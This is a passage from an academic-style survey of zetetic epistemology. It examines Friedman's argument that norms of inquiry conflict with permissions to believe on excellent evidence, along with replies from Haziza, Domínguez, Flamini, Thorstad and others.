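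One could also reject step 6 by saying that a person absorbed in counting has no evidence about the cello. Psychologists have found that people concentrating on one task often fail to report plainly visible objects. When volunteers counted basketball passes in a video, about half failed to report a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested how much such people miss, in experiments with 25,000 participants. In one experiment, participants judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer while an unexpected red line appeared to one side. When the 28.6% who said they had noticed nothing unusual were asked which side the line had been on, 63.6% of them chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

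So people take in some information even when they deny noticing anything, but a slight advantage over guessing falls far short of excellent evidence. A better reply for Friedman is that her argument only requires the counter to have some evidence she could follow at the expense of the count. The counter's memories supply plenty of it, however little she sees. Anyone who doubts that the counter has evidence about the cello can replace the cello in step 3 with the ten thousand miles.

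### Requirements, ideals and states of belief

Many epistemologists think that evidence can require belief and not merely permit it. If we replace "may" with "ought" in the two permissions, people ought to judge whatever they have excellent evidence for, and ought to come to know whatever they are in a position to know. Before this change, the person counting windows could comply with every norm by counting, since nobody has to use a permission. Now she will violate a norm whatever she does. If people may do whatever they ought to do, the norms also contradict each other, because she ought to make a judgment that ZIP forbids.

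However, this second contradiction is less of a problem for traditional epistemologists, because there are reasons to weaken the requirement norms that are independent of inquiry. Haziza points out that these norms would require someone who has excellent evidence for two propositions to judge both at once, although people cannot form two beliefs at the same time. Mark Nelson argued in 2010 that there are epistemic permissions to believe but no epistemic requirements. A traditional epistemologist who agrees with Nelson avoids the conflict between requirements but still accepts the evidence permission, and so still faces the original contradiction.

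One could also keep the requirement norms as ideals. Nobody can believe everything their evidence supports, but perhaps people do better epistemically the closer they come to it. Friedman replies that the ideal believer and the ideal inquirer would then be very different. Suppose the counter spends the hour watching people instead of counting windows. At three seconds a judgment, she could form 1,200 well-supported beliefs. This would bring her much closer to the ideal for belief than counting would, but she wouldn't find out how many windows there are. If she counts properly, she succeeds as an inquirer but falls far short of the ideal for belief.

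This mismatch is milder. Ideals rank people's performances without permitting or forbidding anything, so no judgment is both permitted and forbidden. Two rankings can also disagree within a single domain. For example, speed and accuracy are both good in a typist, but the fastest typist may not be the most accurate. The mismatch is a problem only for someone who thinks that doing well epistemically is just believing as much as one's evidence supports.

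The remaining tension concerns norms on having beliefs. Feldman and Conee's principle is about which attitudes a person is justified in having at a time, so an evidentialist may think that a case about forming beliefs does not affect it. Having a belief, unlike forming one, takes no attention away from the count. So if the norm on belief only permits the counter to have any belief for which she has excellent evidence, it does not directly contradict ZIP.

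Friedman needs a bridge principle to derive a contradiction. It must connect having a belief with forming it, for example by saying that anyone who may have a belief may also form it. She thinks such a principle is plausible because the best explanation of why someone ought to form a belief seems to be that they ought to have it. Haziza gives a counterexample to the general idea. Suppose students may not use their phones during an exam, and one of them takes a picture of himself. He may have the picture on his phone, even though he was not allowed to take it.

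Haziza thinks the same is true of a well-supported belief that someone forms when she should have been concentrating on something else. If she reconsiders it once she is free, with the same evidence, she should keep it. He seems right, since it would be strange if the counter had to give up her belief about the cello later that evening because she had formed it at a bad moment.

Without a bridge principle, the permissive norm on having beliefs leads only to the awkward result that the counter may have a belief she may not acquire. The student is in much the same position with his picture. The corresponding requirement causes more trouble, because if the counter ought to have the belief about the cello now but can get it only through a judgment that ZIP forbids, she cannot comply with both norms, even without a bridge principle. This is a problem for Feldman and Conee but not for McGrath,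 who does not equate justified belief with obligatory belief.

### Why limited attention matters

Friedman's main argument uses permissions rather than requirements, so she is not complaining that epistemology is too demanding. That complaint applies to norms that require people to believe everything their evidence supports.

Friedman's argument is different from Gilbert Harman's idea of clutter avoidance, which is that people should not fill their minds with trivialities. Someone counting the windows may have to ignore information that matters to her a great deal. She may badly want to know whether her train home is running, for example, but an announcement about it may come just when she needs to concentrate on counting. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues add that the belief that one's neighbour will take an umbrella to work can be clutter even for someone who has no urgent task and can form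 the belief without effort. Friedman's case depends on both urgency and the need to concentrate.

The conflict arises because people have limited attention and time. Flamini observes that an inquirer without these limits would never face it, since she could count the windows while learning everything else within reach. The conflict still matters for epistemic norms, even if it stems from human weakness, because the two permissions are supposed to hold for everyone at all times. If even one person is ever epistemically forbidden to make a judgment for which she has excellent evidence, then the evidence permission is false as stated.

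### Whether "may" is epistemic in both steps

Steps 5 and 6 of the derivation contradict each other only if "may" has the same sense in both. If ZIP is a practical norm, step 5 means that it is practically impermissible for the counter to make the judgment about the cello, and step 6 means that it is epistemically permissible. Both can be true, as in the oyster case.

Falbo compares the conflict to an example from Robert Nozick. A mother hears courtroom evidence that convinces everyone else her son committed a grave crime. The evidence supports believing he is guilty, but the belief would make her miserable. Nobody concludes from this that epistemic norms are incoherent.

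Domínguez sets out Friedman's argument in numbered steps, with premises that include the claims that ZIP is epistemic and that the epistemic domain is coherent. Friedman counts ZIP as epistemic because it guides people towards knowledge. A critic who denies that ZIP is epistemic can keep the epistemic domain consistent, but Friedman points out that the same contradiction can arise among the norms of inquiry. If the permissions to believe and to come to know are norms of inquiry, then the norms of inquiry both permit and forbid the judgment about the cello, whether or not any of them is epistemic. To avoid the contradiction by separating the domains, the critic has to deny both that ZIP is epistemic and that the two permissions are norms of inquiry.

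## The argument for one domain, and knowledge gained by eavesdropping

Suppose a diner has to work out quickly what she owes on a restaurant bill because the waiter is standing at the table. Instead of doing the sum, she listens to the people next to her and hears that one of them had twenty-eight guests for Thanksgiving. She believes it, and since it is true and she heard it clearly, she now knows it. Friedman uses this case to show a difficulty for her own view. The diner could not follow the conversation and do the sum at the same time, so under ZIP she should not have formed the belief. Since Friedman counts ZIP as an epistemic norm, she has to say that the diner made an epistemic mistake by coming to know something.

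The diner would have made the same mistake by counting the ceiling tiles, so the rudeness of eavesdropping is irrelevant. Friedman objects only to forming the belief at that moment, and does not claim that the diner should now try to forget what she heard.

Most people would agree that the diner should have been doing the sum, but few would call learning about Thanksgiving an epistemic error. Friedman accepts that it was one because she thinks the other ways out of the conflict are worse.

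### Four ways out of the conflict

One could accept the inconsistency and say that, epistemically, the diner both is and is not permitted to form the belief. Friedman rejects this because she thinks the true epistemic norms should not regularly contradict each other. A milder version treats the permission to follow one's evidence as a default that ZIP can override. That is consistent, but the diner is still not permitted to form a belief for which she has excellent evidence. Friedman points out that this differs little from giving up the permission.

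Traditional epistemologists will prefer to separate the domains and say that the diner made only a practical mistake. Friedman replies that practical norms would then have a lot of influence over belief, since they would regularly forbid forming beliefs that epistemic norms permit. This does not seem much of a problem, since norms from one domain often forbid what another permits. Friedman's main reason for rejecting separation is her positive argument that the two domains are one.

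Hardly anyone will deny that inquirers should take the means to their ends, but one might reword ZIP so that it no longer clashes with the permissions. As Friedman states it, ZIP has narrow scope: if the diner wants to know her share, she ought to do the sum. A wide-scope norm would forbid only the combination of wanting to know her share and not doing the sum. With W for "she wants to know her share" and M for "she does the sum", the two versions are:

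- Narrow scope: if W, then O(M)
- Wide scope: O(not-(W and not-M))

The diner can comply with the wide-scope norm by losing interest in the bill. So the norm does not forbid the belief about Thanksgiving outright, and there is no contradiction.

Friedman still finds the result strange. The wide-scope norm forbids the diner from forming the belief while wanting to know her share, but nothing in the permissions indicates that anything is wrong with doing both. Friedman also argues that some people cannot escape the requirement by changing what they want. The diner has to pay, and if she therefore ought to want to know her share, then O(W) and the wide-scope norm together entail O(M), which restores the conflict.

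But this inference is valid only if "ought" has the same sense throughout, and the need to pay a bill looks like a practical reason for wanting to know. If O(W) is practical and the wide-scope norm is epistemic, nothing follows about what the diner epistemically ought to do. The wide-scope norm is therefore a better response than Friedman allows, though anyone who adopts it has to accept the strange result about combinations. Requiring only the means that inquirers believe to be necessary would not help, because the diner knows that she has to do the sum.

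Friedman prefers the remaining option, which is to reject the permissions. She denies only that people may always believe what their evidence supports, not that they usually may. In place of the blanket permissions, she expects permissions to follow the evidence when doing so serves one's inquiries in the right way. She does not work this out, and it can be read strictly or leniently. On the strict reading, people may form a belief only if it helps with some inquiry of theirs. On the lenient reading, they may form any well-supported belief that does not get in the way of one. The diner's belief is impermissible on both readings. But if somebody with no question in mind notices that it has started to rain, believing so is permissible only on the lenient reading.

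The lenient reading is enough to remove the contradiction, and the strict one creates a problem. The person who notices the rain has excellent evidence and is not neglecting anything. If he still may not form the belief, then there are things people may not do although no norm forbids them. Friedman concedes that her view could lead to such gaps and that they are uncomfortable. They would also violate the link between "ought" and "may" that she used to derive the contradiction, since that link implies that people ought not to do anything they may not do.

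### The case for a single set of norms

Friedman admits that she cannot specify exactly which norms belong to each set and show that the two sets coincide. Instead, she argues more loosely for each half of the unity thesis.

At first glance, it seems natural to her to say that every epistemic norm is a norm of inquiry. Epistemic norms tell people how to acquire and manage information, which is what inquirers do. She offers this less as an argument than as a challenge. Anyone who disagrees has to say what epistemic norms are, and why people should conform to them, if not because they are trying to find things out. A traditional epistemologist can answer the first part by pointing out that people have beliefs that can be rational or irrational whether or not they are inquiring, but it is harder to say why anyone should care about this.

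Friedman argues that every norm of inquiry is epistemic because of the purpose of inquiry. People inquire because they want to know or understand something, and norms of inquiry guide them towards that goal. She thinks norms that guide people towards knowledge are epistemic in some important sense, even if nobody can define "epistemic" precisely. One might object that a person can violate ZIP and still gain knowledge, as the diner did. But so can someone who is closed-minded or uncharitable, and epistemologists usually count the norms against these vices as epistemic. Friedman answers the further objection that norms of inquiry are about actions by pointing out that epistemologists already discuss epistemic norms for assertion, which is also an action.

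She adds that the traditional view draws its boundary in an arbitrary place. Epistemologists try to say how people can end up with knowledge when they form beliefs, but ignore everything people do beforehand to get it. "What's so special about the moment of belief formation?" she asks. She calls this narrow focus temporal parochialism. She accuses evidentialists of a second kind of parochialism, because they tell people what to do with information that happens to come their way but not how to get the information they need. An evidentialist can say what the diner should believe about her share once the waiter has told her the price of the wine, but not whether she should ask him.

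In *Zetetic Epistemology*, Friedman supports the charge by comparing two ways of learning. People learn some things by accident, as when they smell coffee in the morning. They learn others by design, as when someone knocks on Jess's office door to find out whether she is at work. The astronomer John Herschel argued in 1831 that observation and experiment differ in degree rather than in kind, and suggested calling them passive and active observation. Friedman thinks the same is true of learning by accident and by design, which makes it hard to see why only one should be open to epistemic evaluation. She also points out that gathering evidence is never a mere bodily movement, because it always involves learning something.

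The comparison is not quite fair to the traditional view. Traditional epistemologists evaluate the belief that Jess is at work just as they evaluate the belief that there is coffee. They leave out only the knocking, and Kelly's distinction between reasons for belief and reasons for inquiry gives them a principled reason to do so. Feldman and Conee's principle also applies to a belief for as long as someone has it, not only when it is formed. Friedman is right that traditional epistemologists ignore how people get information, but they can reply that this is a separate subject rather than a neglected part of their own.

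Even if the charge of parochialism succeeds, it doesn't support the full unity thesis, because it gives epistemologists a reason to count many norms of inquiry as epistemic, but not all of them. In *Zetetic Epistemology*, Friedman says that the broader epistemology she explores requires norms of inquiry to be epistemic only "by and large". Her verdict on the diner requires only that ZIP be epistemic, so other norms of inquiry could be moral or practical.

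### Knowledge, justification and permission

Friedman herself points out a further problem with rejecting the permissions. Two plausible principles lead from knowledge to permission:

- Knowledge to justification: if someone knows p, her belief in p is epistemically justified.
- Justification to permission: if someone judges p and the resulting belief is epistemically justified, it was epistemically permissible for her to judge p.

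Applied to the diner, they lead to a contradiction:

1. The diner knows that the person at the next table had twenty-eight guests.
2. So, by the first principle, her belief is justified.
3. So, by the second, it was epistemically permissible for her to form it.
4. But ZIP forbade her to form it, and on Friedman's view ZIP is epistemic.

Together the two principles imply that whoever comes to know something was permitted to do so, which is effectively the knowledge permission. Friedman therefore cannot reject that permission and keep both principles. She says at least one of them has to go, but not which.

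Suppose she rejects the first. Then the diner knows about the guests although her belief is not justified. But her evidence is as good as anyone's. If a friend who has already paid overhears the same remark, his belief is justified and hers is not, even though they know the same thing. It is also unclear what happens once the diner has paid. If, as Haziza holds, she should keep the belief when she reconsiders it later, then either she should keep an unjustified belief or paying makes the belief justified.

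Rejecting the second principle is easier. The diner's belief is then justified, although she was not permitted to form it when she did. Haziza's example of the exam photo is compatible with this, because it concerns only permission. He can still say that a belief is justified only if the person was justified in forming it, which explains why wishful thinking leads to unjustified beliefs. The diner formed her belief on good evidence, but at a bad time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on epistemology distinguishes kinds of cognitive success that consist in complying with a demand from kinds that consist in realising something of value. If justification is a kind of value, a justified belief can be good even if the believer should have been doing something else.

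One problem with this solution is that the case for the evidence permission relied on the step from justification to permission. Without that step, a theory of justified belief would no longer settle which beliefs people may form. The solution also makes the unity thesis harder to defend. If the diner's belief meets an epistemic standard that has nothing to do with her inquiry, then epistemology seems to be partly about something other than inquiry. Friedman could reply that a standard that only evaluates beliefs is not a norm, because it does not require, permit or forbid anything. But evidentialists also forbid people to believe what their evidence clearly counts against, and she would have to show that this norm is also a norm of inquiry.

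Other philosophers have questioned whether it is always all right to come to know something. Friedman mentions Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's work on "unreasonable knowledge" as a possible precedent. In *Surprising Suspensions*, Willard-Kyle (2021) argues that people should sometimes suspend judgment even though they would gain knowledge by believing. The verdict on the diner is therefore less unusual than it sounds. Friedman admits in *Zetetic Epistemology* that such verdicts are troubling even apart from the conflict between norms, but she thinks it is too early to abandon the project because of them.

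### Two people who look up the same film

Domínguez does think epistemologists should abandon it. He argues that the revisions would be more extensive than Friedman expects and that her reasons are too weak to support them.

He begins with Erika, who is out for a walk with nothing else to do when she remembers that the local cinema is about to rerun her favourite film. She checks the cinema's website on her phone and learns that there is a showing at eight. Eric, the estate agent who should be checking a property before a viewing, forms the same belief from the same reliable website, but he runs out of time to check the bathroom. On Friedman's view, Erika was epistemically permitted to form her belief and Eric was not.

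Domínguez thinks the two differ only practically. People generally decide which of their questions to answer first by considering what they need to do. So if epistemic permission depends on the order of someone's questions, it depends indirectly on practical matters. Some philosophers already accept such a dependence, which they call pragmatic encroachment. On the usual version, how much evidence a person needs to know something depends on what is at stake in acting on it. Eric's case is stranger, because little is at stake in when the film starts, yet his need for a bathroom makes his belief about the film impermissible.

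Domínguez concludes that, if ZIP is epistemic, a judgment is epistemically permissible only if it is also practically permissible. This goes too far, because ZIP ignores non-zetetic considerations. When the window factory calls about a welding accident, the counter's next judgment about the windows may be epistemically permissible but practically foolish. Practical matters affect Friedman's verdicts only by affecting which questions come first. Even this limited effect makes Eric's case awkward for her, since most epistemologists would say that he and Erika formed their beliefs equally well.

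A further case is about passing on knowledge. Marcus should be at home researching a school assignment due tomorrow, but he is sitting on a bench, watching the street. He sees a man run past and into number 12. Two policemen arrive, looking for a pickpocket, and Marcus tells them where the man went. On Friedman's view, Marcus was not permitted to form his belief about where the man went. If people may assert only what they were permitted to judge, he may not tell the police either, which is absurd. Domínguez asks why, if he may tell them, people may pass on knowledge that they were not permitted to acquire. Revising the permissions does not help, since the police are pursuing their own inquiry properly when they believe him.

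This may have a simple explanation. Suppose a trespasser sees a barn on fire. He was wrong to be there, but he ought to call the fire brigade. Both verdicts are moral, so a single domain can forbid the act by which someone learns something and still require him to share what he learned. Marcus's case is a problem only if a fault in acquiring a belief carries over to the belief itself. Friedman can deny that it does if she has already accepted that justified beliefs can come from impermissible judgments.

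### Authority and correctness

Domínguez's more damaging criticism is of Friedman's reasons for the unity thesis, which he first tries to state as strongly as he can. He starts the case that norms of inquiry are epistemic from the fact that people can comply with a norm on what to believe only by doing something, such as forming the belief or refraining from giving it up, so norms on belief bring some norms on action with them. One might then extend this to every action that promotes having the right beliefs, including gathering evidence.

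But two sets of norms can be closely connected without being one set. Domínguez points out that gathering evidence helps cause a person to believe as she ought, whereas forming the right belief is itself believing as she ought. People also have voluntary control over their inquiries that they lack over their beliefs. These differences could put the two sets of norms in separate domains, even though they share a goal.

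His answer to Friedman's challenge about the point of epistemic norms is more original. He grants, for the sake of argument, that people have reason to follow these norms only because they want answers to their questions. But he distinguishes a norm's authority, which is whether people have reason to follow it, from what the norm counts as correct. For example, someone writing a shopping list for herself may have no reason to care how she spells "tomatoes", but "tomatos" is still a misspelling.

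The diner's belief is likewise correct by the usual evidential standard, though that standard has little authority over her when she has no interest in the number of guests. So epistemic norms could matter to people because people inquire, without the content of those norms depending on what anyone is inquiring into, in which case the permissions need no revision.

The same distinction reveals an ambiguity in the argument that ZIP is epistemic. As Domínguez reconstructs it, the argument has two main premises:

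- A norm on action is epistemic if and only if it promotes having the beliefs one epistemically ought to have.
- A belief is one that a person epistemically ought to have if and only if it correctly settles a question she is trying to answer.

If "ought" is about authority, the second premise is plausible but the first is not, because whether a norm is epistemic should depend on its connection to correct belief. If "ought" is about correctness, the second premise is doubtful, because the diner's belief is correct even though it settles none of the questions she is trying to answer. The argument needs a single sense of "ought" that makes both premises true.

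Domínguez may even have conceded too much, since evidential norms seem to have authority over Kelly's cinema-goer although she never wanted to know how the film ends. He can withdraw the concession, but Friedman cannot, because she thinks her view has the advantage of explaining the authority of epistemic norms by their role in inquiry.

### Belief as the closing of a question

Friedman has also defended the connection between belief and inquiry by asking what belief is. Her argument starts from three stories about Inspector Morse, the fictional Oxford detective, which first appeared in *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) and return in *Inquiry in Epistemology* (2024). Somebody has shot a doctor through her window. In the first story, Morse investigates as he normally would. In the second, he shot her himself and pretends to investigate so that nobody will suspect him. In the third, he also only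 pretends to investigate, because an old enemy has planted false memories that make him believe he shot her. All three Morses question the same people and collect the same things, but only the first is inquiring into who killed the doctor.

Friedman's explanation is that only the first Morse is curious about who did it. Being curious or wondering about a question means treating it as open, which she argues is just suspending judgment about it. Believing an answer means treating the question as closed, even if the belief did not come from any investigation. So everyone who believes something or suspends judgment has taken up a position in inquiry, even if they never do anything about it.

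This gives Friedman an argument for a single domain, where before she had only a challenge. If believing something means closing a question, then norms on belief are norms on when to close questions, and closing questions is part of inquiry. On this account, even the person woken by a loud bang treats the question of whether there was a noise as closed.

Friedman borrows an example from Kelly to argue for extending epistemic norms to the rest of inquiry. A man, Tom, hears a strange noise behind him, turns round and sees a cat. Kelly says that Tom was instrumentally rational in turning round and epistemically rational in believing that the cat had made the noise. Friedman replies that Tom made two moves in a single inquiry, and that both were reasonable responses to his evidence. She sees no reason for epistemologists to evaluate one and ignore the other. She concedes that her account of belief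 does not by itself show that epistemic norms extend beyond belief, but she thinks it makes restricting them to belief look even less principled.

A traditional epistemologist could accept this account of belief and still keep the restriction. Something can be defined by its relation to an activity without falling under the norms of that activity. A bachelor is by definition unmarried, but a rule about how bachelors should keep house is not a rule of marriage. The person woken by the bang is not pursuing an answer to anything, so norms on her belief are not obviously norms on the pursuit of answers. As for Tom, Domínguez agrees that forming the right belief fulfils the aim of an inquiry, and he takes this as a reason to treat forming the belief differently from the steps that lead to it. Friedman considers the objection that evidence alone can justify Tom's belief but not his turning round.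 She is not convinced that this is true, and asks why it would matter so much if it were. Traditional epistemologists can answer that the difference determines what counts as a reason. A bribe could be a reason for Tom not to turn round, but not a reason to think that there was no cat.

The account also makes the diner's case harder for Friedman. By believing what she overheard, the diner closed the question of how many guests there were, and she had excellent evidence for the answer. She did nothing wrong with respect to that question, but she neglected the question of what she owed. If norms on belief are norms for closing questions, then the evidence permission looks like a sensible norm of inquiry, since it lets people close a question when they have excellent evidence for an answer. But then the evidence permission and ZIP are conflicting norms of inquiry. To avoid the conflict, Friedman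 has to say that excellent evidence does not entitle the diner to close one question while she should be attending to another. Friedman's account of belief gives no independent reason to accept this.

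## Whether one judgment can be both permitted and forbidden without contradiction

Suppose someone is counting the windows of Grand Central and will miss her deadline if she loses even a few seconds. A bus passes. Nothing forces her to look, but she looks away from the building and correctly judges that a bus is passing. ZIP forbids this judgment and the evidence permission allows it, which is a contradiction if both norms are epistemic. Friedman avoids the contradiction by giving up the permission. Other philosophers hope to keep both a norm of inquiry and a norm of belief, so they have to explain what, if anything, she did wrong.

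### Changing the instrumental norm

Under a wide-scope ZIP, the counter may judge that a bus is passing if she gives up her question. To restore the contradiction, Friedman relied on the claim that some people ought to want answers to their questions, but the counter's need for the number looks practical.

Friedman's side has a stronger argument, which does not assume that the counter ought to want the number. People can give up a question, but seldom in the second or two it takes to notice a bus. Suppose the counter cannot stop wanting the number at that moment. Then she can comply with the wide-scope norm only by counting. She cannot both count and judge that a bus is passing, so by Joint Satisfiability she is not permitted to make that judgment. The evidence permission still implies that she is permitted to make it.

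The wide-scope norm removes the contradiction only for people who can drop their question immediately, such as a tourist idly wondering about the windows. Under this norm, giving up a question is also no worse than answering it, so we would need another norm to explain what is wrong with abandoning an important inquiry to look at a bus.

A subjective ZIP would require the counter to take the means she thinks are necessary. Friedman answers that some well-supported judgments would still be impermissible, though perhaps not the same ones. If the counter wrongly believes that she has ten minutes to spare, the subjective norm lets her look at the bus, even though looking will keep her from getting the answer. If she has plenty of time but believes she is late, it forbids a harmless glance. The subjective norm therefore removes the contradiction from the first case but creates one in the second,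 and the contradiction remains in the original case, where she knows how little time she has.

Flamini denies that merely wanting an answer creates a duty to find it, and would replace ZIP with a principle about reasons. Steglich-Petersen had already proposed one in *An Instrumentalist Unification of Zetetic and Epistemic Reasons*. As Flamini presents it, if there is reason to find the answer to a question, there is also reason to do anything that has some chance of helping, and that reason is stronger when the chance is better.

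Believing the right answer counts as helping an inquiry, because nobody can find an answer without believing it. Steglich-Petersen therefore proposes that reasons for belief are a subclass of reasons for inquiring. On this view, someone who is counting has a reason to believe that a bus is passing, but her reason to count outweighs it. That is no more contradictory than having a reason to go out and a better reason to stay in. But if she has no reason to find out anything that bears on the bus, she has no epistemic reason to believe it is there, even if she sees it plainly.

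Flamini objects that this principle yields too many reasons. Suppose a man has promised a diabetic friend to find out how much sugar would kill someone with the disease. He could find out by feeding sugar to diabetics until they died, so Steglich-Petersen's principle gives him some reason to do it. Flamini thinks he has no such reason, not even a heavily outweighed one. He prefers a more general principle, that anyone with a final reason to figure out an answer has a reason of corresponding strength to take means to figuring it out. The man then has a reason to do something to find the answer, but not to run the experiment. By "final" Flamini means a reason that does not derive from a further aim. Since he also holds that people always inquire for the sake of something else, the principle would work better without the word "final".

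Flamini himself points out that the new principle does not remove the contradiction. Suppose a man gives his niece sesame cookies and then realises that she is allergic to many seeds, though he does not know which. He ought to find out at once whether sesame is one of them, so he ought to take steps to find out. He cannot do that while constantly learning irrelevant things about the room, yet under the evidence permission he may learn them. The counter is in the same position when one glance will prevent her from getting the answer.

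Flamini's further claim that duties to inquire are always practical does remove the contradiction. He accepts that some reasons to inquire are epistemic, since it is epistemically better to know than to be ignorant, but he denies that there are epistemic duties to inquire. So practically the counter ought not to look at the bus, but epistemically she may still judge from her evidence that it is passing. But then it hardly matters whether we use ZIP or Flamini's replacement, because a practical ZIP would not contradict an epistemic permission either. His solution depends entirely on classifying the duty as practical, which Friedman disputes.

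### Which questions to take a stance on

Haziza accepts for the sake of argument that ZIP is epistemic, and revises the norms of belief instead. He thinks that a norm requiring people to judge whatever they have excellent evidence for conflates two questions, what to take a stance on and which stance to take, and that evidence settles only the second.

He has reasons for saying this that have nothing to do with urgent inquiries. Someone who knows that a bus is passing also has excellent evidence that a bus or a camel is passing, that a bus or a submarine is passing, and so on without end. The usual requirement would have her believe all of it. Following Feldman and Ralph Wedgwood, Haziza makes the requirement conditional:

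- If one has excellent evidence for p at t, then one ought to be such that, if one takes a doxastic attitude to p at t, one judges p at t.

With D for "she takes an attitude to whether a bus is passing" and J for "she judges that one is", the counter's requirement is:

O(not-(D and not-J))

She can comply by taking no attitude to the bus and continuing to count, which also satisfies ZIP. A loud horn might make her look up and form the belief involuntarily. But Haziza points out that Joint Satisfiability implies that nobody ought to do what they cannot do, so ZIP would not require her to avoid forming the belief in that case.

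In our case, though, the inquirer chose to look. On Haziza's account, she violates ZIP but complies with the norm on belief, because once she took a stance, it was the right one. If she had carelessly mistaken the bus for a fire engine, she would have violated both. This seems a sensible way to distinguish an inquirer who is only distracted from one who also misjudges what she sees.

On Haziza's permissive version, if one has excellent evidence for p, then if one takes an attitude to p, one is permitted to judge p. The person counting has taken an attitude to whether a bus is passing. If it follows that she is permitted to judge that a bus is passing, the contradiction returns, because ZIP still forbids the judgment. Haziza replies that the norm permits the belief only given that she takes an attitude, and leaves open whether she may take one.

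For this reply to work, the permission must remain conditional even when the condition is met. Some ordinary permissions are like this. A father tells his daughter that she may not go out tonight, but that if she does, she may take his umbrella. If she goes out, taking the umbrella is not a further offence, though she is still forbidden to be out with it. Read this way, Haziza's permission does remove the contradiction, but then excellent evidence no longer gives anyone an unconditional permission to judge.

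Haziza also considers whether the conflict returns when people have beliefs to correct. Suppose the counter believes, against her evidence, that no buses run on this street. Having to stop and revise that belief now would spoil her count. Haziza says she has to revise it only if she reconsiders it. Even apart from the count, a norm requiring immediate revision of every unsupported belief would be inconsistent, because someone with two such beliefs cannot revise both at once. An evidentialist may find this too lenient, since somebody who never reconsiders an unsupported belief never violates the norm on revision. To say that the belief is still faulty until it is reconsidered, Haziza would need a separate norm on having beliefs.

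### An inquiry and the belief it produces

Thorstad thinks ZIP and the evidence norm do not apply to the same thing. He argues for this by analogy with practical decisions, where philosophers commonly assess how someone decided separately from what they decided. For example, Mudge sees a child drowning in a lake and tosses a coin to decide whether to save her. It lands heads, so Mudge saves the child. She forms the intention she ought to have, but she ought not to have formed it by tossing a coin.

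Conversely, someone can decide in the way she ought to and still form the wrong intention. Suppose the only lifeguard on a beach sees a dozen swimmers caught in a riptide. She quickly picks the nearest and resolves to save him, because more people would die if she used a slower method. But he is a strong swimmer, and she could have seen that another was in more danger, so she ought to have intended to save that person instead.

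Thorstad uses Shelly Kagan's term "evaluative focal points" for the things we can assess, such as intentions and ways of deciding. He uses "level tension" for cases where the assessment of a process differs from the assessment of what it produces. Consequentialists, who judge everything by its results, brought such cases to prominence because their theory implies that a good way of deciding can lead to a bad decision. They argued that this was regrettable but consistent. Thorstad observes that non-consequentialists can also think that Mudge intended well and deliberated badly.

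How much tension there is depends on the term used to assess the decision and the intention. Deciding in a blameworthy way rarely produces a praiseworthy intention. If being rational means responding correctly to one's reasons, Mudge's intention is irrational too, because she formed it in response to a coin. The lifeguard's case still shows a tension, since she decided rationally but had more reason to save someone else.

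Thorstad similarly understands the evidence norm as permitting a belief, not the start of an inquiry that leads to it. So it was irrational for the person counting to turn her attention to the bus, but her belief that it is passing is rational. There would be a contradiction only if the same thing were both rational and irrational.

Friedman's permission, however, is about judging, which differs from both looking at the bus and having a belief about it. When the permission to reach a supported belief through inquiry conflicts with ZIP, Thorstad rejects the permission. So he agrees with Friedman that excellent evidence does not always permit people to form a belief. He objects that she attributes this permission to traditional epistemologists who were talking about something else. His objection is fair in the case of Feldman and Conee, whose principle is about having attitudes, but less clearly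 so for epistemologists who assess beliefs by the reliability of the process that forms them.

Friedman considers the suggestion that epistemic norms apply only to states of belief. She does not find it plausible that these norms have no bearing at all on the judgments people make, and she thinks that restricting them to states would not remove their tension with ZIP. Thorstad welcomes this tension as an instance of what he calls level tension. His position is consistent as long as the norm on belief only permits, and does not require, the person counting to believe that a bus is passing.

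Requirements are harder for Thorstad to handle. The lifeguard ought to use her quick method and ought to intend to save the swimmer in more danger, but she cannot do both, because the quick method leads her to the nearest swimmer. Joint Satisfiability then implies that she is forbidden to do either, although she ought to do each. The same problem arises if the person counting ought to believe that a bus is passing and ought to keep counting. Thorstad can avoid it by denying that Joint Satisfiability holds across focal points. That may be right, since how to decide and what to decide are different questions, but it needs an argument. For evidentialists who think evidence requires belief, whether the focal point view avoids the contradiction therefore depends on a dispute about the logic of "ought".

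### Limited minds and the rationality of procedures

Thorstad's *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* places this distinction within the study of bounded rationality, or how people should think given their limited time, attention and memory. In the 1970s Herbert Simon urged students of rationality to examine how people choose as well as what they choose. Simon took an indirect approach, counting a choice or belief as rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. A more direct approach is to assess the procedure and its result separately.

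Gertrude, who runs security for a large shop, wants to know whether a customer, Bonnie, has been stealing. She has seventeen hours of video. The first hour gives her extremely convincing evidence of theft, but she watches the other sixteen before making up her mind. On the indirect approach, either her belief is irrational or wasting sixteen hours is not a fault in her inquiry. On the direct approach, her inquiry is irrational and her belief is rational. Thorstad calls this strategy "deny nothing" because it keeps both sorts of norm.

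The bus case does not support the suggestion in *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* that the indirect approach may underlie Friedman's argument. Friedman derives her contradiction from two verdicts on a single act of judging, so she does not need to assume that faults in an inquiry are also faults in the resulting belief. If she gives up the inference from justified belief to permissible judgment, she can agree with Thorstad that nothing is wrong with the belief about the bus.

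The paper also argues that, when the two assessments differ, the assessment of the inquiry is often more informative. Fatima, who is worried about how she will heat her home, has to choose between two brands of beans. She judges that the brand she recognises is better value, although the prices and weights she has noticed show that the other is. Working this out would take attention that she needs for her bills. Thorstad thinks that her inquiry may be rational and her belief irrational, but that it would be mean-spirited to dwell on the belief. He denies none of the traditional norms on belief, but thinks that some of their verdicts deserve less attention than epistemologists give them.

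In his book *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024), Thorstad separates the norms further. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes the book as a significant break with standard practice in epistemology, because it lets practical considerations affect epistemic assessment. Thorstad still counted some norms of inquiry as epistemic when he first proposed the focal point view, but in the book he recognises none and assesses inquiries by weighing every kind of reason together. On this view, the counter's looking and her belief are different things to assess, and different kinds of norm apply to them. Even someone who denied that "ought" works differently at different focal points could no longer derive an epistemic contradiction.

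Alexandra Peláez, writing in the same Syndicate symposium, doubts that inquiry lacks standards of its own. If someone deciding which cereal to buy starts considering scissors, the inquiry has gone wrong because scissors are irrelevant, whether or not considering them has practical drawbacks. By the same reasoning, looking at the bus would be a fault in the count even if the counter had plenty of time. Thorstad answers that an inquiry can be bad by the standards of inquiry, but it does not follow that one ought not to conduct it that way. He adds that choosing a cereal is a practical inquiry, so if relevance matters there too, that is hardly evidence that the standard is epistemic.

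### Guiding inquirers and assessing believers

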